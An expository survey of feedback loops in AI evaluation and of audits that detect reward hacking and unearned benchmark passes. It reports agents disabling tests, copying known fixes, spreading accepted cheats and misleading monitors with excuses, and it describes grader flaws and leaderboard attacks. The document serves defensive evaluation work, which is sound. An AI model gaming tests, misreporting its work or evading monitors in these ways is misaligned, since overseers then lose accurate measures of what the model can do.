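*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that self-rewarding is stable, proving that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. In its analysis, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and the model fails on a prompt if its most likely answer has a probability of one half or less. The proof tracks the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of that most likely answer. If p is 0.9 on every prompt, the average is 1.11 whether the answers are right or wrong. The proof therefore guarantees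 that the model becomes confident and consistent, which is useful only if its most likely answers are usually correct.

### Agents that grade their own progress

An agent can create a loop without any training if its verdict on one change determines what it builds on next. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to increase sign-ups on a website by editing its pages. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, the page size, the number of steps and the text length.

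In each round the agent made a change, and an evaluator decided whether to keep it or restore the previous version. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs of six rounds for each. The site began with 33.3 sign-ups on average:

| Who decided | Kept changes that did not help | Helpful changes rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
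| A stronger model that read the files | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% by design | 0% by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. In one run where the agent judged its own work, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise and an email field, expecting each to bring more sign-ups, but sign-ups fell to 91.

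The stronger model had the full files, the latest changes, its own earlier verdicts and a warning in its instructions that decorative edits could reduce sign-ups. It still approved a redesigned header that reduced sign-ups by 23. It could not see how the simulated visitors would respond to the page.

A second task tested whether missing information was the problem. The site now had to meet five visible requirements, such as containing an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model approved no useless changes, while half of the changes the agent approved for itself were useless. In a further test of the original task, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the simulator had accepted each change. It finished with 110 sign-ups on average, close to the 113 it reached when it also saw the sign-up figures, so most of the benefit seems to have come from blocking bad changes.

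Three runs per evaluator are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and the size also depends on how the researchers programmed the visitors. A measured outcome can be the wrong target. When the agent removed email verification, sign-ups rose, but the stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The experiment counts the rejection as a mistake, though a real business might make the same decision.

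### Search systems tested with their own labels

Evaluators test search engines using relevance labels, which record how well a document answers a query. They increasingly get these labels from language models because human labelling is slow and expensive. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) pointed out that if a model can label documents well, a developer can also use it to rank them. Evaluators would then be using the model's labels to test a system that contains the same model.

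Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this with systems submitted to TREC, an annual test of search technology. They reordered every system's results using labels from an LLM tool called UMBRELA, then scored the systems twice, once with the same labels and once with human labels.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the rankings order differently. Before the reordering, the rankings of the top 60 systems disagreed on 8% of pairs, giving a tau of 0.84. Afterwards they disagreed on 18%, and tau fell to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the UMBRELA labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels.

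The reordering improved results according to the human labels, so using UMBRELA inside a search engine is reasonable. The mistake is using it again to measure the improvement. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51 before the reordering and fell to 0.44 after it, so much of the disagreement about the best systems had other causes. Noise may be one of them, since people had labelled results for only 27 queries.

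A team at TREC also exploited the labels deliberately. It ranked the results of 15 preliminary searches using an LLM's judgments, and its entry came fifth under the automatic labels but 28th under the human ones. A developer may be able to game the scores without the exact judge. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) got near-perfect scores from an LLM judge when they could obtain or predict parts of the evaluation, such as its prompt.

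### Cheats that spread once a checker accepts them

A wrong pass can also become evidence for other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents to report tasks they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy the tests. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases.

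Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated when the instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

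Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to isolate the label's effect. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. This fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Rejection only partly helps because the record still shows agents a method that passes the test. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

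A warning from an honest teammate helped much more when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Cheating also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

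Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model is more honest may depend on the task. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and all the tasks involved programming. No one knows how often such chains start in ordinary use.

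### Tracing what a score depends on

An evaluator can look for loops by drawing a lineage graph, a map of everything that helped to produce a score. Parts of this method come from *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which recommends recording which model versions the systems and judges use, leaving out judges that share a system's lineage, and comparing automatic rankings with human ones. Finding cycles in a graph is a standard problem in computer science. The combined procedure below and the example that follows it are illustrations that no published work has tested.

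1. List every model, judge, data set, rubric and score as a node, with a separate dated node for each version.
2. Draw an arrow from one node to another if the first helps determine the second, as training data does for a model.
3. Merge all versions of the same item into one node. The dated graph has no cycles, because a later version cannot influence an earlier one.
4. Find the strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where arrows lead from each node to all the others. A component with at least two nodes contains a loop, and so does a single node with an arrow to itself.
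5. Mark the external anchors and follow their arrows to each score. Then use the dated graph to check how recently an anchor entered.

Suppose a company has a customer-service assistant. In January, staff grade 500 answers, and the company uses their verdicts to train a judge. Each month it scores the assistant's conversations with the judge, then trains the next assistant and the next judge on those with the highest scores. After merging the monthly versions, the graph has five nodes:

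| Node | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts | Judge |
| Judge | Score |
| Assistant | Score |
| Score | Training set |
| Training set | Assistant, judge |

Arrows lead from the score to the training set, from the training set to the assistant and the judge, and from both of those back to the score. These four nodes form a strongly connected component. No arrow leads back to the human verdicts, so they are outside the loop and can serve as an external anchor.

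The merged graph shows that the anchor reaches the score, but the dates show that the human verdicts influence June's score only through the five monthly scores before it. No new outside evidence has entered since January, which corresponds to L = 1 in the toy model.

If the company stops retraining the judge, the arrow from the training set to the judge disappears. A smaller loop remains, from the score to the training set, then to the assistant and back to the score. The fixed judge is outside this loop but isn't an external anchor, and the assistant can still learn to exploit its errors. The company could lower L by having staff grade a fresh random sample each month and including their verdicts in the score.

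Anchor nodes can be hard to identify. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) divides tools into observers (such as sensors and database queries), computations (such as sorting) and generators (such as language models). It describes an agent that calls a tool named "risk expert", receives the answer "High risk" and records it as an observation, although the tool is another language model. An evaluator should therefore classify a source by how it produces its results rather than by its name.

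The graph also does not show how strong an influence is. Web text now includes a lot of writing by language models, and developers train new models on it, so a complete graph might put most models in one loop. To keep the graph useful, the evaluator has to leave out weak influences, and may misjudge which ones are weak.

### Shared ancestry needs a separate check

Suppose a judge and an assistant both come from the same base model. In a dependency graph, arrows lead from the base model to both of them, and from both to the score, but none leads back. A search for cycles therefore finds nothing, even though the judge and the assistant may share errors and the judge may show self-preference.

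The evaluator finds shared ancestry by following the arrows backwards from each judge and each system it grades, and looking for nodes that appear in both histories. A match shows that a common source exists but not whether it distorts the score. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a way to measure any distortion in systems that answer from documents. The researchers secretly insert false claims into the documents a system reads, then give the judge the original documents and the system's answer. A crossed design then shows whether each judge handles errors from its own model family differently.

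### Tests when the lineage is unknown

When a developer keeps its training data secret, the evaluator may have to infer a loop from the scores. It can test for one by removing a source and recomputing the result. Suppose four judges score system X at 90, 82, 81 and 83, and system Y at 84, 83, 82 and 83. X leads by 84 to 83 on average. Without the first judge, Y leads by 82.7 to 82, so the evaluator should investigate that judge's connection to X.

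This test cannot prove that there is a loop, because the first judge may have detected a real strength that the others did not. It can also miss a loop when two judges have learned from the same scores, because removing either one leaves the other's influence in place. The evaluator should therefore try removing them together as well.

The other test compares the trend in the score with fresh outside evidence. Suppose an assistant's internal score rises from 80% to 90% between two rounds, while people approve 80% of a new random sample of 400 answers in each round. The difference between the two human results has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a real improvement of 10 points would almost certainly have been visible, but one of 3 points could easily have been missed. The company must also keep these answers and verdicts out of training, or they will become part of the loop.

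Comparing only the final rankings can miss problems. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic and human scores ranked the systems identically, although their agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric. Internal measures can't replace outside evidence either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that failures such as collusion between a model and its checker can go unnoticed while the reward rises.

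### Loops that work

A loop can produce real progress if it contains a check that the model cannot influence. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, training used the model's majority answer only if the answer also passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. One of the three models tested averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when training used the known correct answers.

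An anchor can be useful without being perfect. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. The study translated ordinary language into formal statements automatically, and about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong. In another study, only 25% to 39% of a checker's approvals were correct, yet using it to adjust the weight of each vote still improved on majority voting. Using it to discard answers outright made the results worse.

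The amount of outside evidence needed also depends on where it is used. In one study, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems deliberately, but not when they selected them at random. In an experiment with a deliberately planted loophole, using the correct reward every tenth step was enough to keep learning from stalling permanently. Preventing the worst collapses required using the correct reward every second step, and even then the model kept exploiting the loophole.

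*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to judge whether its own solutions were correct also made it better at solving problems. A program provided an outside check by comparing solutions with known answers.

### Is self-grading circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that when one language model judges another's output, the justification is "circular by construction", and a better judge cannot fix it. Their theorem assumes that the system treats statements from agents and tools as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements generated by language models influence which other statements it accepts. Under these assumptions, the system can treat a generated statement as fact because another generated statement supports it.

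The argument identifies a real design fault, and its proposed remedy, labelling tools by type, is sensible. But the proof shows only that one statement can influence the status of another of the same kind. If a second model checks a claim and no path leads from the claim back to that model, the lineage graph contains no cycle. The second model may still be unreliable or share the first one's errors, but neither makes the check circular.

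Romanchuk and Bondar also define justification so that a language model's output never counts as an observation, however accurate it is. This rule is reasonable for an audit trail, but it provides little information about how often the model is right. In Park and Choi's second task, the judge made no errors once the requirements were visible in the files it read. Its verdicts were useful because they were based on evidence that anyone could check.

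*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues more cautiously that self-training needs a signal from outside the model's own preferences, and that a second model is not enough because the two tend to drift into rewarding each other. The collapses in long training runs support the need for an outside signal, but majority voting produced large gains on small sets of questions, so a single self-assessment can still be informative. The longer a loop relies on its own assessments, the more it needs new outside evidence.

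## How audits detect passes that were not earned

An audit provides outside evidence about a score by checking how the system achieved it. Auditors look for unearned passes, which are tasks marked as solved even though the system did not do the intended work. They can attack a benchmark before anyone uses it, read the records agents leave during a run, or compare results that should agree if the passes are genuine.

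Much of the research concerns two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are usually longer. Human developers have already solved all of these problems, so every task has a reference solution. A program accepts an agent's solution if it passes the tests for that task.

### Attacking a benchmark before use

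Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, present BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. It first maps how a benchmark runs and where the grading program handles material that a tested agent can influence. It then searches for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from earlier incidents:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
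|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution while it works |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs or interprets submitted material in a way that gives the agent control |
| Open judge instructions | A submission can contain text that steers an LLM judge |
| Weak matching | The grader accepts answers that merely resemble the right one |
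| Gaps in logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on reports that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

Finally, BenchJack builds an exploit designed to get the highest score without solving any task. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

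Wang and colleagues applied the tool to ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger because most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect one.

The researchers then had another agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. A small repair cannot separate an agent from a grader that runs in the same process, for example, so the designers have to rebuild that part of the benchmark.

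Wang and colleagues continued for three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had responded well. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. A typical benchmark would probably improve less, because they had chosen the four with the soundest designs.

A result of zero also means only that this attacker found nothing more. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the exploit scored 73% on OSWorld in an earlier audit by the same team. The exploit in the later audit scored above 90%.

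Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how the rate of unearned passes depends on the model attempting them. Rajan asked Claude models to write code patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the reference solution to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8%.

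A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong, because a problem can have several good solutions. On 21.8% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch differed on an input that the problem description covered, which is stronger evidence of an error. The 49 tasks came from only two software projects, so the rates for the whole benchmark may differ.

Running the patches beside the reference solution also exposed false alarms. When Rajan hid the reference from the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the model's passing "exploits" matched the reference because the model had solved the problem.

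### Whether models used the loopholes

Scanning a benchmark can reveal a loophole, but auditors have to read the records of runs to learn whether a model used it, as Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. Without those records, a developer whose model scored well on one of BenchJack's ten benchmarks could fairly object that the model never tried the exploit.

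Rajan looked for signs of a wider effect in 134 public sets of results. Models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty, but this comparison is misleading. An attacker can hack a task only if it can write a passing patch, and such tasks are probably easier to pass honestly too. A modest excess remained when Rajan combined three runs of the attack and compared the hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass.

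Some published scores included copied work. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers came from fixes it found in the projects' version histories.

Wrong solutions can also pass without any attempt to cheat. Rajan examined 873 agent runs that another team had kept as training data because they passed their tests. An LLM reviewer judged 6.9% of the runs to be wrong fixes, and two further model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts.

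### Reading the records of runs

Hamin and Edelman estimated how often cheating had produced a success in past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of security challenges | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
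| CVE-Bench, on known software vulnerabilities | Crashed the server instead of using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also shares of all logs, including failed attempts, so cheating accounts for a larger share of the passes.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a method in which several language models read each log along with a list of known cheats for that benchmark, examples of what to flag and ignore, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that the log shows cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average was at least 5. Knowing the intended solution helped the reviewers a great deal, because an unusual but legitimate method can otherwise look like a shortcut.

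Later audits of SWE-bench Pro found much more cheating. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing whether they had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the version history, restricted internet access and reran the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

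Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14. If the seal affected only those tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve about three quarters of them without looking up the answer. A model may therefore be able to solve a task even if its pass was unearned and the run did not demonstrate that ability.

Cursor has a commercial interest here, because Jain presents CursorBench, the company's own benchmark built from non-public code, as a better kind of test. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

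### The September 2026 study of unearned passes

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 passing runs on five agent benchmarks. They call a pass a violation only if the record shows how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that the bypass affected the grade or was meant to. Other unearned passes indicate a weak grader. In one case, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file, and the grader still accepted them.

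A program first marks suspicious steps, such as access to the version history, and then a language model judges the whole run. A second model challenges the verdict by trying to establish a violation if the first found the pass legitimate, or by testing whether the evidence holds if the first found it unearned. A third model settles disagreements. This changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

The results for SWE-bench Pro varied widely:

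| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The figures are shares of tasks rather than runs, and a task counts if any passing attempt at it involved a violation. The fall in the newest models may partly result from the sample, because a model that stops copying a solution may fail the task and drop out of the comparison. However, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment, because access to the internet and to version histories varied between models.

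Evidence for the judges' accuracy is limited. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31 when they used all three categories. The automatic verdicts matched all 31, but a method with a 9% error rate would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. Those 31 runs were also the clearer cases, since the two researchers had agreed on them.

### Why a repair needs fresh runs

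A repair can stop a recorded exploit but leave other routes open, so the usual check of repeating the exploit to confirm that it fails is not enough. Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with one SWE-bench Pro task. Their repair stopped the exploit that an agent had used to reach protected material, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed the copy, none of the new attempts reached the material, and one passed honestly.

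A new agent can look for routes to the answer that replaying an old run does not test. In another task, three models had found the same reference material in different online repositories, so the researchers cut off outside network access, since blocking individual addresses would have been useless. Only one new attempt then passed, which showed that the repaired task was hard but still possible. The study tried this procedure on only three tasks.

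A repair can also make a test reject correct work. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference solution. Rajan discarded those tests and, where possible, ran code to check an LLM judge's claims that the remaining tests blocked an exploit. The judge was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases checked.

Careful human repairs also leave some tasks open to hacking. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version, which took engineers 404 hours. Rajan's attacker still hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from that version.

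### Comparing results that should agree

Auditors can sometimes detect gaming without knowing how it happened. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then grades the finished programs with a second set of tests that the agents never see. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the agent worked towards the visible tests and neglected the rest of the specification. An honest but careless programmer could produce a gap too, so the auditor still has to read the code.

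Rewriting the questions is a similar check for memorised answers. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) includes model results on original and paraphrased benchmarks, and treats a significantly lower score on the paraphrases as a sign of possible contamination.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 500 questions correctly only in their original wording and 10 correctly only when reworded. Its score drops by 6 points on the reworded questions, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.4, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rewording may have made the questions harder. The auditor can check this by testing a model that finished training before the benchmark appeared. If that model also loses 6 points, the first model's drop is not evidence of contamination.

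A sudden gain on only one benchmark is another warning. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the SWE-bench Pro score of the company's Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump, and the developers soon found an exploit.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed much of the ambiguity by making tasks impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In some tasks they changed one expected value, and in others they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty one, so any pass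 indicated a violation.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. These models are old, but the experiments on test conditions are still useful. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on ordinary tasks.

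The rates describe behaviour on tasks that cannot be passed honestly, so they do not give the share of unearned passes on a normal benchmark, where an agent can often solve the task properly.

Impossible tasks also need quality control. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark, found that some of the altered test files were broken, for example because they would not compile, and removed 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 66 of the 348 with conflicting tests.

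Other researchers have adapted the idea. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) ran 600 attempts at 20 small programming tasks. It counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its solution still passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the original file. The second condition catches agents that leave the tests alone but write code to recognise them. *Truthgate* (2026) uses the LiveCodeBench tasks to study ways to check agents against a record they cannot edit, and Vaid used ImpossibleBench problems in the experiments on how cheating spreads.

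### How contamination tests work

A developer that holds the training data can search it for test questions. *IronLLM* (2026) describes searching first for five-word sequences that also appear in the test questions, with rarer sequences counting for more, and then for training examples with a similar meaning. A similar example counts as contamination only if it also asks for the same thing as the test question.

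Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared three methods, all of which use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. In one experiment they took eight samples of text, half of which had been in the training data, and tested four sizes of the open model Pythia on each:

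| Method | How it looks for contamination | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Tests whether the model finds the suspect text more predictable than similar text it has never seen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Does the same, but generates the comparison text artificially | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Checks how often an added example from the same data set makes the model less confident | 16 of 32 |

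CoDeC reported contamination in every case and was right in half of them. The best method needs unseen text of the same kind as the benchmark, which auditors rarely have. If the comparison text differs in style or difficulty, the method can wrongly report contamination. Across all of Zarzecki and colleagues' experiments, which covered 25 models, only 201 of 335 results were correct. They conclude that these methods can support a developer's records of its training data but cannot yet replace them.

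A test that finds nothing may simply have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of questions m that an auditor needs:

m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of questions the model saw in training, and e is the difference between the average detector scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. The formula assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real contamination. If e is 0.5 and 10% of the questions leaked, the auditor needs about 2,500 questions. With 500 questions, the test would detect the leak about 30% of the time.

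Shihab and colleagues found that the sample sizes from this formula failed in all nine of their direct trials, so they recommend simulating the actual test in advance. No sample is large enough if the leaked questions leave no trace in the answers that the auditor can see. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that common detectors become less reliable when the training data contains paraphrases, and that no detector can certify that a benchmark will stay clean.

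### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable version of SWE-bench and linked it to OpenAI's tracking of risks from autonomous AI. In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which explains why it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow improvement.

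At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Most of the faulty tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the problem description or checked for extra features. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence of the opposite error, that incorrect solutions could pass.

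OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about each task, in exchanges of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. This is stronger evidence of memorization than a statistical test, provided that GPT-5's prompts did not reveal the answers. OpenAI used another model to check for this.

The two faults made each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the description never mentions, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a capable model may fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Its written reasoning for one of them referred to a feature from a later version of the software.

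Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Engineers named tests that let incomplete work pass as the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks, while an AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions.

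### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of the cheats but also flags 2% of the honest runs. It flags 90 of the 100 cheating runs and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or 31%, are right. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Runs that involve cheating | Cheats caught | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are right |
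|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 95% |

When cheating is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few cheats does. The second row is realistic for complex tasks. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, LLM monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Some agents gave a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted it.

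The number of flags is also a poor estimate of how common cheating is. In the first row, the detector flags 2.88% of runs, nearly three times the true rate. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct this by subtracting 2% from 2.88% and dividing by the difference between 90% and 2%, which gives 1%. But if the detector flags 2.5% of honest runs instead of 2%, the corrected estimate falls to 0.4%. A low estimate therefore depends heavily on how accurately the auditor has measured the false alarm rate.

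A second reviewer helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If it were also as accurate, both would flag the same 81 cheating runs and about four honest ones, so 95% of the runs flagged by both would be cheating. But real reviewers may misread the same action. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that every model triggered a flag on one task by inspecting the system's configuration, but the task was to repair a faulty build, so this was probably ordinary engineering.

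Signals from inside a model have the same problem. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked an internal pattern associated with a task going badly. The pattern rose before the cheat in 85% of cheating runs, but 73% of honest runs also reached, at some point, the level seen in cheating runs. If 1% of runs involved cheating, an alarm set at that level would be correct less than 2% of the times it went off, even if it caught every cheat.

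### After a flag

Because so many flags can be wrong, a person should read the flagged steps before anyone changes a score or accuses a developer. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that AI reviewers cite the relevant messages so people can find them quickly, and that evaluators keep the human verdicts to test later versions of the detector. The human reviewer should also check whether the agent broke a rule it was given. CAISI found that its own instructions did not forbid agents from looking up answers to the security challenges.

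The evaluator must then decide how to rescore the run. Suppose an agent passed 80 of 100 tasks and reviewers confirm that ten passes were unearned. Counting those ten as failures gives 70%. Removing them gives 70 out of 90, or 78%, which assumes that the agent would have done about as well on them as on the rest. Rerunning the ten tasks in a sealed environment measures how well the agent does on them, and is fairer if the original rules were unclear. If the rules were clear, counting the passes as failures removes the reward for breaking them.

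Evaluators should then close the loophole for every model and test the fix with new runs. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but lets agents install software and visit approved websites in security tests, where people would normally do the same. Evaluators can also add hidden checks or move to private and changing tests, which the next section covers. Developers should be careful about using the detector in training, since a model trained to avoid flags may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

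Finally, the evaluator should publish the old and new scores, how many flags people confirmed, and the detector's known error rates. Sharing the run records lets others find what the first audit missed. After researchers discovered that agents could find future fixes in SWE-bench's version histories, outsiders could check earlier leaderboard entries because the run records were public. If the test questions must stay secret, CAISI suggests releasing records for a representative subset of tasks.

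## Private, random and changing tests

Audits find gaming after it has happened, but an evaluator can also make gaming harder in advance by limiting what developers learn about a test. The evaluator can keep the questions secret, but developers still learn something about the answers from every published score, and a long series of scores shows them what kinds of task the evaluator tends to choose.

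### How scores reveal hidden answers

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, gives competitors test cases without the correct labels. Competitors submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on part of the test. Kaggle uses the rest for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises the public score without any understanding of the task.

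Suppose every label is 0 or 1. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that were right at least half the time, and takes their majority vote on each case. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random submissions, the majority vote would be right on about 58% of the public cases but only 50% of the others. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels behind the public score.

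Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often competitors could submit, which kept k small. It also rounded scores to a thousandth of a percentage point, but rounding does little against this attack unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

### The Ladder mechanism

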